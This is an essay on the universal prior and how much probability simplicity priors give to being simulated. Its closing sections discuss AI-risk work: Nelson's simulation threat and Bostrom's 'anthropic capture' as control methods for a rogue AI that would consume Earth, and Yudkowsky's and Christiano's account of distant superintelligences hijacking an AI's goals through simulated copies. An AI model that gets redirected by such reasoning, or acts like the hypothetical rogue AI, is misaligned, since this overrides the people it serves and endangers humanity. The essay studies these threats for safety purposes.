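# Simplicity priors and the weight they give to being in a simulation

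## How the universal prior turns program length into probability

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to explanations before any evidence comes in, giving higher probabilities to simpler ones. Suppose a reasoner uses such a prior and only ever receives a growing string of 0s and 1s, perhaps from a camera or its optic nerves. Many different worlds would produce the same string. In some, the string records the reasoner's surroundings, while in others someone running a simulation makes it up to serve their own aims. The reasoner has to decide how probable the second kind of world is. Most of the exact work on this question concerns a prior that Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published in 1964. It defines simplicity in bits, so one can at least try to count the bits each explanation requires.

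### Programs and their weights

Solomonoff treated each explanation of the data as a computer program that prints the data. Comparing programs by length requires choosing a computer to run them on, called the reference machine. It has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when its input includes a description of that computer. Every ordinary programming language corresponds to a universal machine. The usual reference machine reads its input from left to right, prints as it goes and can never erase what it has printed, which suits a record of observations that only grows.

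Programs also have to be self-delimiting. The machine must be able to tell from the bits themselves where a program stops, so no complete program may be the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a code with the four words 0, 10, 110 and 111. The string 0111010110 splits into those words in only one way (0, 111, 0, 10, 110), and a reader can recognise each word as soon as its last bit arrives. The word lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the values of $2^{-\text{length}}$ for any self-delimiting set of words never add up to more than 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Each value is the chance that random coin tosses spell out that word, which for a particular 12-bit program is $2^{-12}$.

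The description length of a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written $K(x)$, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it on the reference machine. A million zeros have a short description. A million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the tosses themselves. The universal prior does not stop at the shortest program, however. It adds up all of them:

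$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ without their last bit, so that adding useless padding to a program does not make it count twice. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe $M(x)$ as the probability that the machine prints $x$ when its input is random bits. After seeing the data $x$, the reasoner predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$.

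This example uses the ten bits 0101010101 and assumes that only four programs matter, with invented lengths. The last two programs start with an 8-bit instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output, so each one spells out the ten bits plus one more.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight, in units of $2^{-19}$ | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 for ever | 12 | 128 | 0 |
| Print 01 five times, then 1 for ever | 18 | 2 | 1 |
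| Copy out 01010101010 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy out 01010101011 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

The programs that continue with 0 have 129 units in total and those that continue with 1 have 3, so the predictor assigns a probability of about 97.7 per cent to the next bit being 0. The pattern is more likely to continue only because the program with the exception in it is longer.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024 and twenty by a factor of about a million. Because all the programs in the sum have printed exactly the data seen so far, the data cannot favor one over another, and their relative odds depend only on the difference in length. If a simulation takes 20 more bits to describe than an unsimulated world, it is therefore about a million times less probable.

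### What the prior guarantees

So far the programs have been deterministic. A source of data may also be a matter of chance, in which case a program computes the probability $\mu(x)$ that the source produces $x$. Write $K(\mu)$ for the length of the shortest such program. The universal prior then has a property called dominance: for every string $x$,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

The bound holds because the reference machine's inputs include some that begin with the $K(\mu)$-bit description of the source and continue with random bits, which represent the source's own chance events. These inputs alone contribute the right-hand side, and the others can only add to it.

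Dominance leads directly to a limit on prediction errors. Score a predictor by logarithmic loss: if it gave probability $q$ to the bit that in fact came, it pays $-\log_2 q$ bits. A coin-flip guess costs 1 bit, a confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing, and having given the true outcome one chance in 1,024 costs 10. The payments over a whole string add up to $-\log_2 M(x)$, because the separate probabilities multiply to give $M(x)$. Somebody who had known the true source from the start would have paid $-\log_2 \mu(x)$. Take logarithms in the dominance inequality and subtract:

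$$-\log_2 M(x) - \bigl(-\log_2 \mu(x)\bigr) \le K(\mu).$$

The total excess loss, over any length of time, is at most the description length of the true source. The philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves a general form of this bound in two lines and stresses that it holds on each individual sequence, not just on average. If the source is deterministic and takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor will give the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each time adds at least one bit to its loss. Rathmanner and Hutter show that, in the same case, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the description length, or about 693 in this example.

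These are theorems, and nobody in the debate over simulation disputes them. They assume that some program computes the source. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this assumption as very weak, while Sterkenburg regards it as a substantive claim about nature that is hard to assess. The theorems also limit the total error but not when the errors occur, which matters if someone else can choose the timing.

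### Two limits: no algorithm, and no preferred machine

No program computes $M$, because some programs print part of $x$ and then run for ever without printing another bit, and no general method identifies them all. One can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each as it finishes printing $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but one can never tell how far below it the total still is. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, and an approximation to a ratio can move away from the true value as well as towards it.

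Any predictor that learns all computable sequences must itself be uncomputable. Sterkenburg sets out the argument for this, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can build an endless sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor considers no more likely than not. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss and so fails to learn it.

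The other limit concerns the reference machine. If a string has a short program on machine $V$, it has a fairly short one on machine $U$ as well, which consists of an interpreter for $V$ followed by the original program. So

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $x$. This is the invariance theorem. A change of reference machine changes description lengths by at most a constant.

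*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the inventors of the measure, as expecting the constant for reasonable machines to be "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". A few hundred bits hardly matter when measuring the information in a long file, but a difference of only a hundred bits changes odds by a factor of about $10^{30}$. If switching machines changes the program lengths of two hypotheses by different amounts, a hypothesis that leads by 20 bits on one machine can trail by 80 on another.

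Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a description length of 1. They consider such machines pathological, like hard-wiring a long number into a computer's circuits, and propose calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed standard machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on the standard, and that choosing the most natural machine to define naturalness is circular. Sterkenburg adds that how reassuring invariance is depends on whether the machines or the data are fixed first. The difference in description length per bit of data vanishes if two machines are fixed and the data then grows, but if the data is fixed first, the difference between two machines "can be literally anything". A reasoner wondering whether it is in a simulation already has its data, and some choices of machine are actively harmful.

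### Laws, initial conditions and a pointer

The programs in the sum print a reasoner's data. A program must do more than compute a universe, because its output has to be what this reasoner observes rather than the position of every particle. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, therefore splits a complete theory into two programs in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), one that generates the universe and another that extracts the observer's data from it. He judges theories by their combined length. The first program contains the initial conditions and the laws, which determine how the universe changes from moment to moment. The second, called the pointer or bridge rule, specifies where in the universe the observations are and how to read them off. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* divides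 a hypothesis in the same way, into a universe and the observer's place in time and space.

Hutter uses an extreme case to show why the pointer's length must be counted. A tiny program can write the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and join them into one endless string. Every finite string appears somewhere in the output, so a complete record of our universe does too. If only the length of the laws counted, this program would beat any theory physicists have proposed. But it predicts nothing without a pointer to where the record is in the string, and specifying that pointer takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

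For a realistic universe the balance is different. As a rule of thumb, Hutter guesses that the known laws of particle physics and gravity would fit into a program of about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and conjectures that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. To find one person he allows 111 bits: 75 to pick the Sun out of all the stars that have ever existed (some $3 \times 10^{22}$), 3 to pick the Earth among the planets, and 33 to pick one human among seven billion. The star count is no firmer than the guess about the laws. The 111 bits also don't cover the instructions for turning the person's nervous system into a string of 0s and 1s (which signals, in what order, from what moment), so a full pointer has to be longer, though how much longer is disputed.

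This table illustrates the sum with small, invented numbers. The left-hand column is the direct hypothesis, a program that computes the reasoner's own universe and reads off the observations with nobody in between. The right-hand column is a program for some other universe in which the same data also appear.

| | Direct hypothesis | Rival universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 1,000 bits | 940 bits |
| Initial conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
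| Pointer | 150 bits | 230 bits |
| Total | 1,250 bits | 1,270 bits |

The rival's laws are 60 bits shorter, but its pointer is 80 bits longer, so the prior gives it only about a millionth as much weight. The rival universe might contain simulators, agents who produce or imitate another reasoner's observations. In that case the pointer has to pick out the data they write, wherever in their universe they write it. The definition of the prior doesn't settle which column has the smaller total. One has to estimate three lengths for each side, none of which anyone can compute, and the answer depends on a comparatively small difference between large, uncertain totals.

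### Simulations that match and simulations that depart

The difference affects predictions only if the simulation's data eventually departs from the real world's. If the simulators copy the real data faithfully and never stop, a program that describes them prints the same string as the direct hypothesis, so its weight always goes to the same next bit. The predictor's forecasts would be the same whether such programs made up a millionth of the total weight or nearly all of it, though a reasoner may still care a good deal about which hypothesis is true.

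A program might describe simulators who copy the data faithfully up to some date and then print something else. No observation before that date can distinguish this hypothesis from the direct one. At that date their predictions differ, and the probability of the false continuation equals the simulation program's share of the weight. If only these two programs matter, that share is about one in a million when the simulation program is 20 bits longer than the direct one, and one in nine when it is 3 bits longer. If it were 10 bits shorter, the odds would be about a thousand to one in favor of the false continuation.

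A model can predict a break from past regularities without involving a simulator. Hutter remarks that for every model of the world there is another that agrees with it about the past but makes different predictions from, say, 2020 onwards. The universal prior limits the weight of such models because their programs must also specify the break, which takes extra bits. Rathmanner and Hutter quantify this for a simple case. After $n$ ones in a row, the universal prior gives a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, that the next bit is 0. The program has to specify $n$, so a break is more probable when $n$ has a short description. It is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though very unlikely in both cases. They find this odd but defensible, since round numbers do turn up more often in the world.

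A program that computes a universe containing simulators doesn't need to include a date, because the date and the false data that come after it can both follow from what the simulators decide. The program's length comes from specifying the simulators' universe and the pointer to their output.

### Is the universal prior an ideal of reasoning?

The universal prior is uncomputable and leaves the choice of machine free, but the case for using it as a guide to belief is that it follows two old maxims. It gives some weight to every explanation that fits the evidence, as Epicurus advised, and more weight to simpler ones, as William of Ockham advised. Dominance also ensures that no computable rival can do better by more than a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction in about the sense in which classical logic solves the problem of deduction, and they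 follow him in calling the result a gold standard. They compare it to searching a chess game tree to the end, which gives perfect play. No computer will ever do this, but programs that approximate it beat world champions. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, takes the universal prior to be the ideal predictor of a single sequence for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, and extends it to learning from a collection of sequences.

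Sterkenburg thinks the gold standard is worth much less than this. His first objection follows from Putnam's argument. A universal method ought to learn every computable pattern and be something a person could follow, but no method can do both. The modern construction of the prior is meant to avoid this conflict by admitting hypotheses that one can only approximate from below. The prior itself then belongs to the class over which it is universal, but the predictions derived from it cannot be approximated even from below, so the conflict remains for predictions.

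He also doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's reliability. The predictor is reliable because of dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis start with some positive weight. One can define the same class of priors without mentioning short programs.

Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal has little content. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on running time under which that method counts as an approximation to the universal prior. (The machine only has to be built so that the method is the one thing it imitates within the limit.) This weakens the comparison with chess, where a deeper search explores the same game tree, because here each reference machine sets its own standard. Every computable approximation also loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. Sterkenburg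 says the advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

He criticizes the use of the prior in machine learning and the philosophy of induction, but his complaint about simplicity applies especially strongly to simulation. If we multiply the weight of one hypothesis about simulators by a thousand and rescale all the weights so that they still add up to no more than 1, the loss bound for every other source gets worse by at most 10 bits, and every long-run guarantee survives. The theorems used to justify the universal prior therefore give no reason to prefer the old weight to the new one. But when two hypotheses agree on all the data so far, the choice between them depends on those weights. Anyone who claims that a reasoner *ought* to give simulators the weight that the universal prior gives them needs a separate reason for counting bits, and for counting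 them on one machine rather than another. Rathmanner and Hutter try to justify the choice of machine by appealing to natural machines. This is a plausible way to rule out the absurd cases, but it is much too loose to settle a difference of 20 bits.

Even if the criticism is correct, it still makes sense to ask what share of the weight goes to simulators when a reasoner does use the universal prior. For a stated reference machine, that share is a definite number, even though nobody can compute it.

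## 1997 to 2003: how much a simulation adds to a description

The weight a simplicity prior gives to being in a simulation depends on the kind of simulation. For some kinds, describing the simulators as well as the world takes extra bits that the direct hypothesis doesn't need, and the odds against being in one are overwhelming. For others, the odds depend on which of two long descriptions is shorter.

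### The cost of a hard-coded departure

Start with a program that contains no simulators. It computes our world, prints the right observations up to time $t$, then breaks its own laws and prints something else. Such a program contains the whole direct hypothesis, a description of $t$, and a description $d$ of what happens afterwards. Apart from a few bits to join the parts together,

$$\text{length} \approx \text{length of the direct hypothesis} + K(t) + K(d).$$

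Suppose $t$ is an arbitrary second in a 30-year record. Thirty years contain about 947 million seconds, just under $2^{30}$, so most of these times take 29 or 30 binary digits. The program must also mark where the digits end, and a standard self-delimiting code brings the total to about 38 bits. Suppose the instruction "print only zeros from now on" takes another 12 bits. The departing program is then 50 bits longer than the direct hypothesis, and its weight is smaller by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

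Some times take fewer bits to specify. Second $2^{29}$ comes about 17 years into the record, and a program can specify it by storing the exponent 29 (about 9 bits) with an instruction to raise 2 to that power (say 5 bits). The time then takes 14 bits instead of 38, and the whole departure takes 26, so the weight is one 67-millionth of the direct hypothesis's. This is 16 million times the weight for an arbitrary second, but still negligible.

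The switch to zeros could come at any of infinitely many times, but by Kraft's inequality the programs for all those times together have at most $2^{-12}$ of the direct hypothesis's weight, or one part in 4,096. Each second that passes normally also eliminates the program that predicted a switch at that second. More elaborate deceptions need longer programs, so they get less weight. If the false data must contain a particular 1,000-bit message with no shorter description, the bound falls to about $2^{-1000}$.

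### When the outer universe is shorter

If the inhabitants of another universe run the simulation, they need our laws in their computer, so a full description seems to need our laws as well as theirs. By that reasoning, if the direct hypothesis takes 1,250 bits, as in the earlier example, and the outer universe takes another 750, the simulation hypothesis would be at least 750 bits longer and hardly worth considering.

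This counts our laws when it need not. A program doesn't have to state anything that follows from what it has already stated. If the inhabitants of the outer universe work out our laws for themselves, or come across them while trying out different universes, then the program only has to describe the outer universe and a pointer to the right data inside it. The simulation is the shorter hypothesis whenever

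$$L_{\text{outer}} + I_{\text{outer}} + P_{\text{outer}} < L + I + P,$$

where $L$, $I$ and $P$ are the lengths of the laws, the initial conditions and the pointer. The outer pointer may be long, because it has to find the computer, the right simulation on that computer, and the observations within that simulation.

With invented numbers, it can go either way:

| | Direct hypothesis | Simulation, data hard to find | Simulation, data easier to find |
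|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 1,000 bits | 700 bits | 700 bits |
| Initial conditions | 100 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Pointer | 150 bits | 560 bits | 480 bits |
| Total | 1,250 bits | 1,310 bits | 1,230 bits |

With the 560-bit pointer, the simulation hypothesis is 60 bits longer than the direct hypothesis and has about $10^{-18}$ of its weight. With the 480-bit pointer and the same outer universe, it is 20 bits shorter than the direct hypothesis and has about a million times its weight.

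### Schmidhuber's program for every universe

An outer universe can be extremely simple. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on one computer. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so that each program eventually gets as much time as it needs. This schedule takes very few bits to write down, but almost every individual universe has no short description, because its history is full of accidents that no short law produces. A program that computes all universes is therefore shorter than one that computes a single arbitrary universe.

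Some of these universes contain their own Great Programmers, who run all the universes again. Schmidhuber pointed out that the chains of programmers are infinite. In this picture, every computable world, including ours, also exists as a simulation inside others.

Simulations don't necessarily get most of the weight. The schedule computes our world along with everything else, so a hypothesis must still specify which part of the output is ours. Hutter later observed that finding our position among all computable universes is as hard as finding the program for our own. If the schedule takes 200 bits, picking out our program takes about 1,100 more and the pointer to the observer takes 150. The total is about 1,450 bits, 200 more than the direct hypothesis. An outer universe saves bits only if it leads to our data in a way that takes fewer bits to specify than listing every possibility and picking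 out ours.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) takes the probability of finding yourself in a particular universe to be proportional to that universe's prior probability, provided that you exist somewhere in it, however hard you are to find there. This formula makes any history that relies on random events on top of simple laws very improbable, for the same reason that a hard-coded departure is improbable. The paper also introduces a speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time.

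### Wei Dai's weights for observers

The cryptographer Wei Dai started a mailing list in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his invitation, *ANNOUNCE* (1998), he suggested Schmidhuber's paper and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as starting points. By June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), he was comparing ways to spread probability over "observer-instants", meaning observers at a single moment.

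One option gave every observer-instant the full weight of its world. Dai discarded it immediately, because the short program that counts through the whole numbers would then dominate. Another divided each world's weight equally among its observers. A third encoded each observer-instant as a string of bits and gave it the universal prior's weight for that string. This third option became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" (another name for the universal prior) plus "absolute self-selection assumption". The assumption is that you should treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with chances proportional to their weights.

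Hal Finney, another cryptographer on the list, explained how this works in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure* (2005). A universe contributes about $2^{-(n+m)}$ to the weight of an experience, where $n$ is the length of the program for the universe and $m$ is the length of the pointer to the experience. The counting program now contributes almost nothing because its pointer is so long. Finney guessed that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized piece of space in the visible universe, and that the whole pointer might need fewer than 1,000. The experience itself would take gigabytes to describe, so specifying an observer in a lawful world takes far fewer bits than describing a brain bit by bit.

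These are rough estimates. Hutter's estimate for finding one person is far lower, at 111 bits, because he did not use coordinates in space. The two estimates differ by more than the amount that decided the nested example above. Finney also found that the pointer becomes astronomically long if quantum events split the universe into branches and the program must specify one of them. He had no solution that satisfied him.

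In UDASSA, the weight of an experience is the sum of the contributions from every universe that contains it, including those where someone is simulating the observer's surroundings, as in the film *The Matrix*. This made the probability of being simulated a ratio of two sums, though nobody had worked out either one. Dai's later list of unsolved questions, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, includes what Solomonoff's method implies about simulation.

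### Bostrom's count and a million copies

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, doesn't use program length. He considered civilizations that become able to simulate their own ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Let $f$ be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that get that far, and $N$ the average number of such simulations each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

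$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{fN}{fN + 1}.$$

If one civilization in a thousand reaches that stage and each of those runs a billion simulations, then $fN$ is a million and all but about one in a million of these people are simulated. Bostrom added a principle of indifference, under which a person with no evidence about which group they belong to should set their probability of being simulated equal to the fraction of people who are simulated. He concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none of those that do run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

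The table compares the probability of being a copy under each method, for one original person and some simulated copies with exactly the same experiences. They all live in the same universe, so their descriptions share the same laws and initial conditions and differ only in the pointers. The example assumes that the pointer to the original takes 150 bits and the pointer to a single copy takes 180, because decoding the software takes 30 more.

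| Method | One copy | About a million copies ($2^{20}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Count observers | 1 in 2 | all but about 1 in a million |
| Program length, with separate coordinates for each copy | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Program length, with a serial number for each copy | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

With separate coordinates, each copy has its own 180-bit pointer, so a million copies have a million times the weight of one, which makes up 20 of the missing 30 bits. With serial numbers, the first 180 bits identify the collection of copies and another 20 pick out one of them. Each copy then has a millionth of the weight of a lone copy, so all million together have the same weight as one. Kraft's inequality applies to serial numbers too, so even infinitely many copies could not have more total weight than the collection.

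Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* holds that even exact copies count. Issa Rice is less sure in the wiki article *UDASSA*, and illustrates the difficulty with the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory in between. If all three awakenings have equally long descriptions, heads gets a probability of 1/3. If describing a tails awakening takes one more bit, to say whether it is the first or second, heads gets 1/2.

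Counting has its own difficulty because it requires a rule for what counts as a copy. In *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), Dai imagined one computer running a mind while a second only copies the first's state after every step. This gives two records of the mind but only one computation of it, and he did not know whether to count one copy or two.

The 30 bits in the table are invented, but Leuenberger (2021) argues in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* that the true figure is large. He describes a philosopher who learns that a scientist has scanned his brain and is now simulating him in a copy of the room. If he leaves by the red door, the original will receive money, but the copy will be tortured to death. The blue door is painless for the copy and earns the original nothing. The philosopher can't tell which one he is, so he compares the lengths of the programs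 needed to describe his mind in each case. Both programs need the same physical laws, and picking one mind out of many adds only the logarithm of their number. The main difference is in how the program gets from physical events to what the mind is computing. For a brain, a program that tracks the movement of electric charge is already close. For a computer, it must also decode the currents, through layers of software, into the shapes and voltages of virtual neurons. Even 20 extra bits would be enough to decide the question, and Leuenberger expects the software to need far more, so the philosopher takes the red door.

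This is a reasonable argument that simulated *minds* are hard to read, at least on ordinary computers. (Leuenberger says chips built to work like neurons would make the choice harder.) The argument is weaker against simulations in general, because the universal prior requires only a string of observations. Simulators could write that string in plain binary, which might be easier to read than a brain. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney predicted that we should be surprised to find ourselves running on small, fast hardware, where minds are hard to locate, unless there are enough such minds to compensate.

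### Why Dai gave up UDASSA

Dai had abandoned the idea by September 2007, when he wrote two messages that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The first describes a prisoner inside a computer simulation whose captor throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the captor makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner, for 91 in all. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and all will give the same answer. A correct answer wins financial support for the prisoner's family. Weighing observers equally gives a probability of 0.91 that the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer no, because that answer supports the family in nine of the ten outcomes. He concluded that decisions should depend on the weight of the outcomes they affect, not the weight of one's own experiences.

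A commenter replied that the universal prior would not give 0.91, because specifying one duplicate out of 90 takes about 6.5 extra bits, which cancels the effect of the copying. This is the serial-number method, and if it is right, the figure goes back to about 0.1. The reply doesn't affect Dai's main point that the prisoner can choose well without knowing the figure.

In his second message, he raised two problems with the universal prior. No reference machine is clearly the right one, and a prior over programs gives no weight to mathematical structures that no program can compute, although nobody has shown that such structures don't exist. Once he had dropped the idea that we are random draws from a pool of observers, he saw no need for a single objective set of weights. The weights could instead express how much someone cares about different outcomes. He moved to updateless decision theory,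 in which an agent chooses a whole policy by its consequences everywhere the agent's decision is made.

### Carlsmith on the prior and on UDASSA

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the universal prior and UDASSA in two essays in 2021. He thought the best argument for favoring short programs was that there are infinitely many programs. At most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit applies at any other threshold, so sufficiently long programs must all be improbable. But the argument permits any ordering of the first billion programs, or of any larger finite number. Like dominance, it therefore doesn't support a penalty of exactly one half per bit.

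Carlsmith was more skeptical of UDASSA. It makes some people more probable than others who have identical experiences, only because a program can find them more easily. In his deliberately crude example, the program finds people by room number, written in binary on a machine with three input symbols. The person in room 1 is then 27 times more probable than the person in room 10, whose number (1010) has three more digits. Carlsmith did not believe that people who bet on being in the lower-numbered room would come out ahead. He granted that unequal weights let UDASSA handle infinitely many observers, since equal weights could not add up to 1.

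His more serious complaint was that nobody knows what UDASSA implies, because nobody knows the shortest way to extract an observer from a universe. Coordinates and serial numbers are two possibilities among others. The shortest program might not even have separate parts for the universe and the pointer, since it could use the same bits for both. He advised against basing important decisions on UDASSA.

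Carlsmith's worries about the universal prior itself included simulation. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. It can imitate any computer, so in principle it could simulate our physics. The universal prior doesn't account for how long that would take. If the grid and a pointer into it have a shorter description than our own physics and its pointer, the prior favors the hypothesis that we live in the grid, even if we don't, and no observation could correct the mistake. Carlsmith also mentioned, without pursuing it, that agents in easily described universes might run simulations to manipulate the prior's predictions.

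## 2007 to early 2016: hostile environments in an agent's prior

The idea of running simulations to manipulate another reasoner, which Carlsmith mentioned in passing, goes back at least to 2007. Over the next nine years, two separate lines of work explained how an agent could take a hostile environment seriously. In one, someone simulates a particular mind to influence it. In the other, there is no simulator, and the choice of reference machine gives the hostile environment its weight.

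### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

In August 2007 Rolf Nelson posted a proposal to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In his scenario, people in 2040 build either a friendly AI or, by accident, a rogue one. The rogue AI's only goal is to calculate some number C to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson asked what anyone could do in 2007 to deter it.

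In response, Nelson publicly promised that if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it in about 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. He will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If it goes ahead, he will shut it down before it finishes C. If it decides not to and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read about the promise on the internet, and it won't be able to tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

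Suppose the rogue AI gives probability $p$ to being the copy. Let $b$ be its chance of finishing C if it is the original and takes the Earth, and $g$ its chance of finishing if it spares the Earth. Taking the Earth succeeds only if it is the original, so it should spare the Earth when

$$g > (1-p)\,b.$$

If $b$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.98, a probability of just over 2 per cent is enough. The threshold is low because C is a finite task that the AI could almost certainly complete without the Earth, and because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation. The threat doesn't affect an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible, because it loses nothing it values when someone unplugs a simulation.

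Nelson knew of a precedent in philosophy, Adam Elga's 2004 paper on "Dr. Evil". In it, a villain learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, who will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in because he can't rule out being the duplicate, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson doubted that Elga himself would surrender in that position.

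On the same blog Nelson listed six things that could make an AI immune to his plan:

- It might destroy the world before it ever considered that it could be simulated.
- Its way of reasoning might reject the idea irrationally.
- Its makers might program in an axiom that its world is real.
- It might have evolved such an axiom.
- It might create large numbers of simulated copies of itself.
- Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to give in to manipulation.

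He considered the first four irrational, because AIs in that situation would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. A correspondent added that the AI might use huge amounts of computing power to see whether its world could keep up. Nelson thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working, and that the stakes might justify trying it.

Bostrom named the general idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, lists anthropic capture among methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside confining the AI and setting tripwires that shut it down. The method can work even if nobody runs a simulation, as long as the AI thinks it likely enough that somebody does.

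David Matolcsi later replaced Nelson's threat with an offer, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A successful future civilization would simulate young AIs and give ten real planets to each one that left its humans alone. Even the paperclip maximiser would want these planets, because they are outside the simulation. Sparing one Earth for a chance at ten planets is worthwhile if the AI thinks it is more than a tenth as likely to be in such a simulation as outside one.

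### Yudkowsky's distant superintelligences

Nelson and Bostrom imagined people using simulations to restrain a dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, pointed out in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (last updated in March 2016) that someone else could use the same method against an AI whose builders meant well. He credited Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with identifying the general problem, and called Nelson's suggestion a less general precedent.

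The AIs at risk are those whose goals refer to the causes of their sense data. Yudkowsky's example is an AI designed to do what its programmers mean. It senses keystrokes, works out who is typing them, models those people, and tries to do what they really want. Its sense data don't directly identify the programmers, so it has to infer who they are, and its behavior depends on what it infers.

A distant superintelligence could exploit this by simulating a great many copies of the AI. The copies need not be exact, provided the AI can't tell by introspection that it isn't one of them. The AI realises that this may be happening and, if the copies greatly outnumber the original, concludes that it is almost certainly a copy. It then takes the superintelligence's simulation to be the most probable cause of the keystrokes, and the superintelligence decides what the "programmers" in that simulation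 want. The original reasons the same way as the copies, so it starts carrying out those wishes in our world, even though its stated goal and its code haven't changed.

The superintelligence never has to send a message, because all the harm comes from our AI's own prediction of what the superintelligence is doing. Yudkowsky uses logical decision theory to explain why our AI would predict simulations. In this theory, an agent takes account of how its choice is correlated with other agents' models of that choice. A superintelligence that reasons this way can treat a decision to run the simulations as if it also determined what our AI predicts. By using a modest amount of computing, it could gain control of everything our AI would ever have been able to reach. The superintelligence would prefer not to run the simulations at all, as long as our AI still expected them.

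Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three assumptions hold:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data using "naturalized induction", which treats the reasoner as part of the world it is trying to understand, or something similar.
2. The AI expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Someone can redirect the AI's goals by changing what it believes about its surroundings.

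His main advice follows from the second assumption. Unless an AI is meant to act with full autonomy, its builders should try to keep it from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. They should also be wary of designs in which a belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe. A check that works directly through the AI's senses, such as a switch the programmers can press, is safer because a distant superintelligence can't control what the AI believes about it. He also hoped for safeguards that would raise an alarm when an AI began to imagine superintelligences planning to hack it.

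The argument also works only if the AI counts observers, as Bostrom did. If program length sets the weights, as in the serial-number example above, extra copies might add no weight, and the superintelligence would have to make its copies easier to locate instead.

Christiano made a related point in the comments on Arbital's page for the article. He said that giving every observer equal weight is a serious failure of learning. An agent based on the universal prior is less vulnerable because it also includes predictors that reject the simulation argument, some of them quite simple. Whether it would give 50 per cent or 99.999 per cent to being simulated is debatable, but those predictors keep it from becoming completely certain.

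Christiano distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, people correct them, and the damage is limited. He still thought this a hard constraint on design, because the mistakes could happen in every prediction system at once and continue until someone stepped in. In the strong form, the AI is, say, 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. He hoped that after the hundredth mistake it would have learned that it wasn't in a simulation.

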